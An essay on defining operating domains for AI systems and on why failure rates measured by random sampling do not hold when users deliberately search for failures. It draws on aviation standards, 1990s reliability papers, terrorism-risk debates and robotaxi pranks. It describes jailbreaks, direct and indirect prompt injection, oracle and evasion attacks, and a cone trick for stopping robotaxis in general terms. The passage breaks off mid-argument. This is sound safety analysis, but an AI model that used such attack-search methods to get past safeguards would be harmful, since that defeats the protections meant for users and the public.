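# Defining an AI system's operating domain when users search for its failures

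## Operating domains, input distributions and the guarantee that sampling buys

The operational design domain (ODD) of a system is a statement of the conditions in which its makers designed it to work and claim that it is safe. The car industry introduced the term for automated driving, where a manufacturer might state that its software is designed only for dry motorways in daylight. Aviation and railway engineers have since adopted it for components that learn from data, and a few researchers now propose it for general-purpose AI systems.

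An ODD usually supports a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a driverless shuttle on a university campus, the top claim might be that the shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers on the campus roads, by day, at up to 25 km/h. That claim needs two supporting arguments, one that the shuttle drives acceptably while those conditions hold, and another that it stops, or that somebody stops it, when they no longer hold. Most of the evidence for good driving comes from tests, and the ODD determines which tests are relevant. For example, a thousand hours of driving in snow add little support to a claim about dry summer roads.

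Reviewers of conventional software can go beyond testing and trace each piece of code to the requirement it was written to meet. They can't do this for a machine-learning model, because a training algorithm sets its parameters from examples. Confidence in the model therefore has to come largely from its training and test examples, and someone has to decide what those examples should represent. Engineers record that decision in the ODD.

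### Lists, sets and distributions

The simplest ODD is a list of permitted conditions that anyone can check one at a time. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, reproduces one from Confiance.AI, a French research programme on trustworthy industrial AI, for a model that looks for welding defects in photographs. Domain experts set limits on the image's brightness, its rotation (−30° to +30°) and the piece's distance from its expected place in the frame (up to 5 millimetres).

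A list of separate ranges leaves out how the parameters depend on each other. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish a domain's taxonomy, meaning its parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, meaning the relations between them. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed, and the right landing speed for an aircraft depends on the weather. Adding the relations turns the list into a set, which determines whether any combination of conditions belongs to the domain. In one of the paper's toy examples, two non-negative quantities may sum to at most 2. The pair (1.5, 1.5) passes a check of each quantity against the range from 0 to 2, but it lies outside the domain because its sum is 3.

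A list or a set does not show how often anything happens. The weld list permits rotations of 1° and 29° alike, though on a real production line nearly every piece may arrive almost straight. A distribution adds this information by assigning a probability to each region of the domain.

Defining the domain as a set or as a distribution changes what an engineer can claim. Let F be the set of all inputs on which the system does something it must not do. If the domain is a set S, the engineer can aim to claim that S contains no input in F, and a single counterexample refutes that claim. If the domain is a distribution D, the engineer makes a weaker claim that is much easier to measure, which is that an input drawn from D falls in F with a probability p below a tolerable level. This claim can be true however many inputs F contains, as long as their combined probability under D is below that level.

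An operating domain built from recorded data can still be a set without a distribution. Christensen and colleagues build an ODD from recorded operating conditions and count a new condition as inside it if it is close enough to the recorded ones. They first merge near-duplicate records and keep visit counts only as documentation, so the counts do not affect the domain's shape. A condition recorded once can therefore affect the boundary as much as one recorded ten thousand times. This suits a monitor that checks whether a system is still inside its domain, but it would be useless for predicting how often the system will fail.

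All three forms describe the input only partly. The weld model receives an image with perhaps a million pixel values, but its ODD limits only the image's brightness, rotation and shift. Countless different images share the same values for all three. An engineer who tests the model on a few thousand photographs from the line is assuming that everything the ODD leaves out will keep varying as it did in those photographs.

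### How aviation defines the domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes the distribution of operating parameters in its definition of the operational design domain (ODD). Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, separates the operational domain (OD) of a whole AI-based system from the ODD of the "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the learned model. The OD covers the operating conditions for which the system was designed. The ODD refines these conditions for the constituent as "the set of operating parameters, together with the range and distribution" within which it has to operate. The ODD also includes dependencies between parameters, so the permitted range of one may vary with the value of another. EASA adapted the first half of this definition from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard on driving automation.

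Several of EASA's other definitions rest on the same idea. In its concept paper, a learning algorithm generalises if its models perform well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. Data from any other distribution are "out of distribution", and EASA warns that this is likely for data collected at another time or in another environment.

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) develop the concept in more detail in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. The four come from Thales, Airbus, NASA's Ames Research Center and a consultancy, and their approach contributes to a joint American and European standard for AI in aircraft. They describe a domain by its parameters, the admissible range of each and, "when relevant", the distribution of occurrences over particular periods of time. The parameters cover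 the environment, such as temperature, wind and image blur; operation, such as altitude and pitch; and the health of the system. The health parameters specify whether the system must keep working with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

One example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which the aircraft should function. The designers assign the take-off part of the envelope to a machine-learning constituent. In this part, airspeed runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (the Mach number is the ratio of airspeed to the local speed of sound), and altitude runs from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The permitted region within those bounds is an irregular pentagon, so some combinations are excluded. The designers then find too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero and above. The constituent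 has to cover the altitudes below sea level by other means.

The example also shows how a specified domain can differ from the real one. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to exclude them, the domain is correct and somebody must keep the constituent out of cargo aircraft. If the designers forgot them, the specified domain stops at Mach 0.4 while the real one reaches perhaps Mach 0.5, and the gap is discovered in service. Errors in the data are harder to notice. Kaakai and colleagues describe a reading of 20,000 feet, well outside the take-off domain, that a processing error turns into 2,000 feet, which looks like an ordinary value.

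The bounds of the take-off domain don't show how often each condition occurs. The domain includes both sea level and El Alto in Bolivia, which lies above 13,000 feet, but far more take-offs happen near sea level. How much this matters depends on whether one thinks of the domain as a set or as a distribution, and aviation sources differ on this. EASA defines an edge case as a situation that occurs rarely, while Kaakai and colleagues define it as a point on the boundary of the domain, where exactly one parameter takes its extreme value. Every take-off begins at Mach 0, the lowest airspeed in the domain, so a standing start at an ordinary airport is an edge case under Kaakai and colleagues' definition, even though it is about the most common situation in the domain.

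EASA likewise sets two requirements for test data, which must cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Completeness concerns the ODD as a set and means that no region goes untested. Representativeness concerns a distribution and means that the test data have roughly the proportions of real operation. An even grid over the take-off pentagon is complete but unrepresentative, while a random sample of actual take-offs is representative but will probably leave corners empty. If a corner occurs in one take-off in 100,000, a random sample of 30,000 take-offs will miss it about three times in four.

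Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, apply the demand for completeness literally. They complain that an ODD is often "a mere list", divide each parameter into bins, and require at least one test in every combination of bins that is physically possible and relevant to safety, however unlikely it may be. They contrast this with drawing tests in proportion to use. Their test case is a collision-avoidance system with five variables. Four of them, with 100, 32, 32 and 60 bins, already make more than six million combinations, and the method's main achievement is to cut the space that needs testing by roughly 60%. They acknowledge that even with full coverage, one passed test in a bin does not prove that the system behaves correctly throughout it.

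EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, of 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with no human present, and invited comments until 12 August. A blog post on the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that it keeps both OD and ODD and describes the pair as a "proxy" for the traceability that learned systems lack. The notice and the draft are both still proposals. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still defined AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". Developers are still largely left to work out how to write down such a domain. *Formulating a Learning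 Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds no further guidance on this and proposes a tabular format.

### The operational profile and the sampling assumption

Software engineers worked with input distributions long before cockpits had learned models. John Musa, a reliability engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, set out the method in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). An operational profile is the probability distribution of a system's inputs in use. Musa built it from the top down, assigning probabilities to types of customer, then types of user, system modes, functions and finally single operations. Testers who draw their tests from the profile spend the most effort where users spend the most time, so if they have to stop early, the operations people use most have had the most testing. The failure rate in these tests also estimates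 the failure rate in use.

A system's failure rate depends on the profile of requests its users send as well as on its software. Suppose that 90% of the requests to a bank's enquiry system are routine and fail once in 100,000 times, while 10% concern disputed payments and fail once in 1,000. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1.1 in 10,000. If disputes rise to 30% of requests after a wave of card fraud, the overall rate rises to about 3.1 in 10,000, even though the software has not changed.

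The step from test to use needs a premise, the sampling assumption: inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, without regard to where the system fails. Stated exactly, it requires a single distribution D with these properties:

- Same distribution: every test input, and every input that arrives in use, has distribution D.
- Independence: the test inputs are independent of one another and of the data on which the developers trained or tuned the system.
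- Stability: D does not change during the period that the claim covers, whatever the system does in that time.

Each property can fail while the others hold. The bank's fraud wave breaks stability, and a test set from one country breaks sameness if the product ships worldwide. A failure of independence is harder to notice. A camera on a landing aircraft may record a thousand frames, but they all show the same runway and sky through the same dirty lens, so they provide far less evidence than a thousand separate landings. Independence also fails when developers fix the failures they find in a test and run the same test again, because the system now depends on the test.

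Independence matters less among the inputs in use. If each of a million inputs fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is a million times p, whether the failures come singly or in clusters. Clustering can still matter a good deal, for example when a hundred failures occur in the same hour.

The clause about where the system fails follows from the formal statement because the input distribution D is fixed without reference to the failure set F. For example, fog is no more likely to form over a runway when the landing system handles fog badly. A strategic source chooses inputs with a goal and can respond to how the system behaves, so its inputs may depend on where the system fails.

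### What a test without failures proves

Under the sampling assumption, a test in which nothing goes wrong yields a definite bound. Suppose that each input drawn from D fails with probability p. One input then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The bound comes from asking how large p can be before a clean run of n inputs has only a 5% chance of happening:

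(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms on both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent draws without a failure, p is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence.

Suppose the developer of a chat assistant draws 30,000 prompts at random from a day's traffic, runs a new model on them, and finds no forbidden answer. The 95% upper bound on p, the rate of forbidden answers, is then 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1 in 10,000, fewer than 5 in 100 such tests would find no forbidden answer. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, which would also require a prior for p. Nor is 1 in 10,000 an estimate of the rate, which may be far lower or even zero.

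Raising the confidence level to 99% replaces the 3 with 4.6, so the same clean run supports a bound of only 1 in 6,500. If one of the 30,000 answers had been a failure, the 95% bound would have been about 1 in 6,300. The bound also depends on the grader, because a test counts only the failures that are noticed. If the automatic grader catches four failures out of five, a run with no flagged answers supports a bound of about 1 in 8,000.

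Dependence between the prompts can weaken the bound much more. Suppose the 30,000 prompts came from 300 people who wrote 100 each, and each person's prompts tend to fail together because they concern the same subject. In the extreme case, where each person's prompts all fail or all pass together, the developer has only 300 independent observations. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, although the report would still list 30,000 prompts.

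Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the number of prompts and the harm a failure can do. A service that answers ten million prompts a day could produce a thousand forbidden answers daily and still be consistent with the test. That may be tolerable for rude replies, but not for failures that can kill people. For those failures, the method has a limit that two papers described in the same year.

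Civil aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be extremely improbable, which by convention means about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing takes three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for one copy of the system and 34 years for 10,000 copies running continuously. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody can establish such rates by running the software. They also ruled out building several versions and multiplying their failure rates, because that requires the versions to fail independently, which testing cannot establish either.

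Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose that a system has run for t hours without failure and that an observer began with no opinion about its failure rate. The observer's probability that it will run for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, but far too little confidence to expect a billion more. They judged that other evidence, such as a good development process or a record of similar products, did not close this gap.

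These limits hold even when the sampling assumption is exactly true, because they depend only on the number of samples. They apply to language models as well as flight software. Supporting the claim that a model gives some catastrophic answer less than once in a billion prompts would take three billion sampled and correctly graded prompts.

### From the flight envelope to the text box

A chat assistant is a program that uses a language model to answer whatever its user types. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Its input, called a prompt, consists of text and, in many current products, images or files. Dividing the take-off domain into steps of 100 feet and Mach 0.01 gives at most about 6,500 cells, few enough to test every one. The number of possible prompts is far larger. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words,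 from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts exactly 100 tokens long.

Prompts differ from physical inputs in more than number, since a camera image also has an astronomical number of possible values. An aircraft moves through its envelope continuously. To reach a dangerous altitude it must pass through the altitudes below, and instruments measure its position all the way, so a pilot or a limiter can act before it crosses the boundary. A user, however, can follow a question about train times with any other string of characters. Nothing physical makes one string more likely than another, so a distribution over prompts exists only as a record of what people have typed so far.

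Developers can still write an ODD for a chat assistant, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes that they should. It observes that most algorithm audits examine a system's general properties without regard to its operational envelope, and it sketches a taxonomy for general AI systems that includes the application as a heading, so that assessors can match risks to uses. A railway company might declare that its assistant answers questions about tickets and timetables. This declaration tells testers what to test and customers what to expect, but it does not stop users from entering other text. To block that text, the company needs a monitor that recognises it, and for open-ended language the monitor is likely to be another learned model. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison because a learned detector brings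 its own training and assurance problem and would itself require another ODD.

Developers of language models also train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, and often add filters that block such requests or the answers to them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what these safeguards are meant to block. It may be a false pretext, an odd format or a string of apparent nonsense, and it is universal if it works across most forbidden requests. Jailbreaks belong to the failure set F, but a random draw from ordinary traffic may almost never hit one. Red teaming is authorised testing that tries to make a system fail. A red team picks prompts it expects to cause failures, so the share that do is not an estimate of p, and finding no failures in 30,000 ordinary prompts does not predict how well the red team will do.

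## Inputs from nature and inputs from people with a goal

A red team works for the developer, but many other people also send a system inputs that they expect to make it fail. Two tests identify them. A source of inputs passes the goal test if a failure of the system would help the source get something it wants, and passes the response test if it changes its inputs after seeing how the system behaves. A source that passes both tests is a strategic source.

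Both tests are relevant to the sampling assumption. People who gain from failures prefer inputs in the failure set F, so the distribution D depends partly on where F is. People who respond to the system's answers can find F without knowing at first where it is, because each refusal or success helps them choose what to try next. D then changes during use, partly because of those answers.

Ordinary drift, such as more haze over runways in years with many wildfires, passes neither test. Engineers can handle it by sampling again, and the new sample supports a new bound that holds until the next shift. EASA asks applicants to identify the in-service data they will record, partly so they can check whether their assumptions about the ODD still hold.

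Rare events don't need even that repair, because they already belong to D and the 3/n bound allows for a test that misses them.

Honest misuse is closer to the strategic case. A passenger who asks a railway company's ticket assistant to translate a letter from his landlord has left the ODD. He may reword his request after a poor answer, which passes the response test, but he fails the goal test because he wants a good translation. A nurse might ask a general assistant about the lethal dose of a painkiller, get a refusal and reword the question until she gets an answer. If the refusal was a mistake, she is looking for the correct behaviour. A poisoner in search of a failure might send exactly the same messages, so the two users would differ only in their goals, which the text doesn't show.

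The response test works better when applied to a group than to a single person. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a web forum and tries it once has not responded to the system's behavior. But the forum's members have tried hundreds of prompts and kept the ones that worked, so the copied prompt is a result of their search. Responsiveness alone can be harmless. Customers learn what an assistant does well and ask for more of it, which changes D but tends to lower the failure rate.

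### The 1993 argument against a fixed profile

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) examines whether reliability engineers' methods could measure security. Littlewood and colleagues objected that existing rankings, such as the levels of the US government's "Orange Book", recorded which safeguards the designers had built in but did not predict how often anybody would break in. They proposed treating a security breach as the counterpart of a system failure and estimating, for example, the rate of breaches or the probability of completing a mission without one.

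Much of the analogy between reliability and security works. Reliability engineers picture a fault as a region of the input space in which every input causes a failure, and a vulnerability fits the same picture. The usage environment corresponds to the population of attackers together with all the normal users. Littlewood and colleagues also separate how a fault originates from how it is triggered, since either can be accidental or intentional. The weakness behind a typical jailbreak is accidental, but the user triggers it intentionally. Littlewood and colleagues thought that existing reliability methods could handle accidental breaches, and they concentrated on intentional ones.

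The operational profile is harder to carry over from reliability to security. Attackers create a threatening environment deliberately, whereas nature is at worst "randomly perverse". An attacker gives up a method once she has exhausted its possibilities, so inputs of that kind become less likely. As she learns the system, she may also invent attacks that neither she nor its owner had imagined. The probability of these attacks starts at practically zero and rises with the time and effort she spends. The profile therefore depends on which attacks have failed and what she has learned, and Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security will never have the fixed operational profile found in reliability.

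Their example of password guessing makes the change easy to calculate. Suppose an attacker guesses at random among 10,000 four-digit codes and never repeats a guess. Her first guess succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000. After 9,000 failures only 1,000 codes remain, so her next guess succeeds with probability 1 in 1,000, although the lock has not changed. She could sell her list of failed codes, and the buyer would start with the better odds. A source that drew codes at random, with no record of past results, would still succeed with probability 1 in 10,000.

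Littlewood and colleagues left open whether inventing an attack enlarges the space of possible inputs or only shifts probability within it. For an assistant that accepts only text up to some maximum length, the second description is enough, because the set of possible prompts is fixed and finite. A new jailbreak was always in that set, with a probability close to zero until somebody thought of it. The space grows when an attack goes around the text box. Littlewood and colleagues count bribing or blackmailing staff as attacks on the wider system, and these are not prompts.

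The authors then questioned their own distinction. Nature also produces inputs that the owner could have anticipated but didn't, and in both cases the owner "merely sees inputs being generated that he had not thought of". A footnote adds that human attackers share much of their culture with the people they attack, so nature at its most extreme may occasionally produce the greater surprise. The authors concluded that these considerations might only require care over the details and not rule out a probabilistic treatment of security, and they hoped that empirical work would settle the question.

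Failures caused by nature and failures caused by people with a goal can be hard to tell apart when they first appear, but the two sources behave differently after a repair. Suppose a landing system misreads the runway in low sun after rain, and also in fresh snow with tyre tracks. If engineers fix the first problem, aircraft will meet tracked snow as often as before. When a developer blocks a popular jailbreak, however, some of the people who used it will switch to another, which becomes more frequent because of the fix. An owner with good logs can check whether the remaining kinds of failure become more common soon after each patch. If they do, and nothing else has changed, the inputs are probably coming from people who respond to the patches.

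Littlewood and colleagues kept probability but treated it as a degree of belief, which can differ between people who know different things. At one extreme, the owner might know every input that causes a breach but not which attacks will come, while the attacker chooses the attacks but doesn't know what they will do. The two can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same breach. Littlewood and colleagues also proposed measuring security against the attacker's effort instead of elapsed time, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach.

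### The dispute over terrorism risk

Analysts of terrorism argued over the same distinction about fifteen years later, with public money at stake. Several methods for ranking threats to American infrastructure used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss.

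Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that multiplying the three terms ignores correlations between them and doesn't show a defender how best to divide a budget. He also objected to assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents without modelling how they pursue their goals as they gain information and experience. He recommended a two-level optimisation in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least damage.

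The choice of method affects how to allocate resources. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared "probabilistic" risk, which arises from chance, with "strategic" risk, which comes from an adversary with an interest in the outcome. They worked out how to divide a limited resource among sites under each kind of risk, assuming that protection reduces damage in proportion to the amount allocated. The best policy against chance concentrates protection on the sites where it has the highest impact, while the best policy against an opponent spreads protection to reduce damage at the most vulnerable sites.

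An invented example shows why. Two depots are equally likely to flood, and a flood would cost £10 million at depot A and £8 million at depot B. The owner has four units of protection, each of which saves £2 million at A or £1 million at B. If all four go to A, a flood costs £2 million there and £8 million at B, or £5 million on average. With two units at each depot, a flood costs £6 million at either one, so putting all four at A is better. But if the threat is an arsonist who can see the defences, he will burn B when all the protection is at A, and the owner will lose £8 million. An even split limits the loss to £6 million, so it is now the better choice.

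Golany and colleagues add that neither policy matches the common practice of allocating resources in proportion. Testing in proportion to use, as in Musa's operational profile, is sensible when customers cause failures by accident. But someone looking for failures may be most attracted to an operation that nobody uses and nobody has tested.

In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the probabilistic methods. They accepted that terrorists, unlike nature, are intelligent and may adapt to defensive measures, and they described game theory and system dynamics as further tools for handling this. But they held that every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and that this conditioning does not differ fundamentally between terrorism and natural hazards. Expected loss could then still serve as a first indicator of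 risk. The defence has some force, because a government has to spend this year's budget despite what it doesn't know, and probabilities let it express its uncertainty consistently. In the National Academies' *The Path Forward*, a committee had also advised the Department of Homeland Security to adopt the three-part framework, but warned that each term is complex in the case of terrorism.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) replies largely with counterexamples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard, so he chooses the middle one. His response makes the ranking wrong, since the attacks at the top now have probability zero. A less confident attacker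 might instead pick whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. The ranking then comes true because he followed it, so a random ordering would have been just as accurate.

Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can do his own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, both sides know that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. If the attacker must act on what he knows, he chooses B. Defending only B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while defending both saves 480,000.

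Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. He learns that it would with probability 0.6, and uses it. Otherwise he turns to A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Defending B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but defending both lightly now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender's original estimates of success are still correct, but the recommendation reverses because the attacker can test his plan before using it.

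Brown and Cox put the chance of any attack at only 0.72 if the attacker could research both plans fully, because he would sometimes learn that neither plan works and give up. They recommend that a defender who doesn't know what research the attacker can do write down the whole range of attack probabilities consistent with the evidence, then choose the defence whose worst-case expected loss over that range is smallest.

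Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't account for knowledge that only the terrorists have. Ezell also objected that toy examples don't prove that the alternative methods would scale. Brown and Cox answered that a toy example is enough to refute a general claim, which is true, but it doesn't establish how often the real estimates are wrong.

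A defender can always write down a probability of attack, as Ezell and colleagues maintained, but it may stop being correct once the defender acts on it or the attacker learns something. The probability of a storm doesn't change for either reason. If a chat assistant's operating domain comes with failure rates for each region of inputs, those rates can become wrong in the same way as the probability of attack. A developer who publishes that the assistant fails most often in a particular language gives honest users a reason to avoid that language and attackers a reason to choose it.

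### Cautious cars, a dead-end street and false satellites

People on roads can have goals too, even though the sampling assumption seems to suit roads well. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to model crossings as a game of chicken in which either the pedestrian or the self-driving car gives way. Pedestrians usually wait today, even where they have priority, because the driver may be drunk or looking elsewhere. A car that always brakes removes that danger. In the model, pedestrians can therefore cross with impunity, and cities may become friendlier to people on foot while the cars lose time in urban traffic.

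The result depends on conditions that won't always hold. According to Millard-Ball's own summary, Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, sight lines and speeds must leave the car enough distance to brake. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars drive themselves, and they may keep waiting while self-driving and human-driven cars share the street, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports. Millard-Ball's paper analyses a model and does not measure what pedestrians do.

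These pedestrians pass the response test, since they learn how the cars behave and adapt. Whether they pass the goal test depends on how the maker defines failure. If failure means hitting somebody, they gain nothing from it and rely on the car to work. If it also includes leaving passengers stuck at a crossing for ten minutes, the pedestrians benefit from that kind of failure. Even on the narrower definition, a forecast based on past traffic can be badly wrong. Suppose people step out in front of a test car on 2% of its passes, and this rises to 30% once they trust it. If the car misjudges the same small fraction of these encounters, it will have fifteen times as many collisions per pass.

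In 2023 the protest group Safe Street Rebel published instructions for stopping an empty robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car treats the cone as an obstacle and stops, according to Futurism's *End of the Road*. The campaign came shortly before a state hearing on whether Waymo and Cruise could run their services around the clock in San Francisco (Fortune, 2023). The group wanted the cars to fail and spread the method because it worked. The method required no access to the software. The state restricted the cars by area and hour, but a cone can stop a car in a permitted street at a permitted time.

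A prank in San Francisco in July 2025 is harder to classify. Riley Walz, a software engineer, gathered 50 people on what he called the city's longest dead-end street, and they each ordered a Waymo at the same time. They did not board, and each paid a $5 no-show charge, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street in Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025). The press reported the prank in October, after Walz described it on social media, and the details seem to rest largely on his account. Bedigan (2025) wrote in the *Independent* that the prank shut down service in the immediate area. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026) reports that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning.

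All 50 orders were valid, and any one of them could have come from an ordinary customer. Only their timing and location were abnormal, so checking each order separately would have found nothing. Futurism reported that Walz supposed the effect was much like the end of a big concert. This is close to the doubt that Littlewood and colleagues raised, and an operator that had prepared for 50 simultaneous orders on any street would also have coped with the prank. An operator can list concert halls in advance, but Walz chose a street where it would be hard for a queue of cars to turn round, and that choice satisfies the goal test. The reports describe a single event, so they contain no evidence that the group adapted its method to the cars' behaviour, although it could have done so on another evening.

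A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Someone with a transmitter on the ground can imitate those signals and make the receiver calculate a false position, which engineers call spoofing. Armed forces do this near conflict zones to mislead drones and missiles, and airliners on nearby routes may pick up the same signals. The transmitter's operator is a strategic source for the drone, but for the airliner he may be more like bad weather, because he gains nothing if it gets lost and does not watch how it reacts. Whether a source is strategic therefore depends on the system that receives its signals. An airline could record spoofing by region and treat it as a hazard with a measurable frequency, though a ceasefire or a new front could make the record useless within a week.

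The operator of a transmitter aimed at the airliner itself could shift the false position gradually, so that no sudden jump alerts the crew. The false signal would also make unreliable the instruments that normally show when the aircraft is nearing the edge of its ODD. A monitor that relied on the false position alone could report that the aircraft was inside its ODD after it had left.

### How standards divide the work

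Engineers have mostly covered the two kinds of source in separate standards. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, such as a camera system mistaking a white lorry for bright sky. It includes misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but leaves cyberattacks to other standards. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity engineering for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems from concept to decommissioning. Manufacturers following it rate how feasible each attack is. The cone on the bonnet fits neither standard well, because nobody broke into the electronics, the car stopped for an obstacle as its designers intended, and the protester was not a driver misusing a feature.

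Aviation makes a similar division. ED-202A and DO-326A are the European and American editions of one process for airworthiness security, which deals with "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft systems. EASA's concept paper on machine learning uses the same phrase and covers information security in a separate section from the safety assessment. Applicants have to identify threats specific to machine learning, reduce the risks and verify that the measures work.

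Two of the threats EASA lists correspond closely to search. In an evasion attack, someone looks for small changes to the input that cause large changes in the output. In an "oracle" attack, which is the response test in practice, someone sends a series of carefully made inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare a more harmful attack. EASA warns that no protection has proved effective in all cases and that an AI system's initial protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants such systems to fail safely under attacks that nobody foresaw, which is advice that applies even without the right distribution of attacks.

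Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, covers both concerns. Paragraph 4 deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), is meant to support paragraph 5. It opened for comment in May 2026, and its text may change before its scheduled publication in January 2027. The draft covers poisoned training data, theft of confidential information and inputs designed to cause mistakes, and it explicitly offers no guarantee against all possible attacks.

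The division is easiest to apply when an attack needs a route that ordinary users don't have. If somebody sends commands to an aircraft's flight computer from a passenger seat, the route alone identifies the act as an attack. The route is less useful for identifying attacks on a car's camera, because a sticker on a road sign reaches the car through the same lens as the sign. It doesn't help at all with a chat assistant, because customers type jailbreaks in the same place where the company invites them to type whatever they like.

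CEN-CENELEC's draft standard takes its definition of cybersecurity from the Act, which refers to "malicious third parties". It is hard to call a subscriber who jailbreaks an assistant an unauthorised third party, because he has an account, a contract and permission to use the text box. Yet the draft also lists direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the system crafted instructions to make it behave contrary to its intended use. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are hidden in a document or web page that the system reads. The definition of direct injection does not mention unauthorised access. The input is an attack because of its purpose and its conflict with the intended use.

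Other terms in the draft come from image recognition and fit text less well. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation compared with a typical one. A jailbreak that consists of two pages of invented legal correspondence doesn't fit that definition. It would have to count as prompt injection, and then only if its sender counts as an attacker. That can be hard to tell from the text, because the nurse and the poisoner may send the same words. A safety engineer would want to know how often the assistant helps the nurse, and a security engineer how often it helps the poisoner, but the log doesn't separate their messages.

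A developer could avoid sorting the messages by treating all traffic as a single population, as Littlewood and colleagues did when they put attackers and normal users into one environment. But they warned that a single process could describe both accidental and intentional breaches only if one also knew how much effort attackers would make over time. A day's traffic shows that effort for only one day. If one prompt in 2,000 is a jailbreak attempt on the day of the sample, 30,000 prompts will contain about 15 attempts, but the share may be ten times higher in the week after a new method spreads online.

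The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk also raises the problem at issue in the argument over terrorism risk. It combines the size of a loss with the probability of the incident that causes it. For a text-based attack, that probability depends on how many people are trying, what they learned from the last patch and what they believe the provider has defended. A provider who estimates it only from last year's incidents ignores the fact that attackers, unlike weather, adapt to defenses.

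## What search does to a measured failure rate

Take again the chat assistant whose clean test on 30,000 prompts put its failure rate p at no more than about 1 in 10,000. Somebody now wants a forbidden answer and starts looking for a prompt that produces one. Four premises together imply that the clean test puts no useful limit on this person's chance of success:

- The failure set F contains failures that the attacker wants.
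- The attacker can try many times.
- The system's replies help the attacker choose better tries.
- A prompt that has worked once will work again, for the attacker and for anyone who gets a copy.

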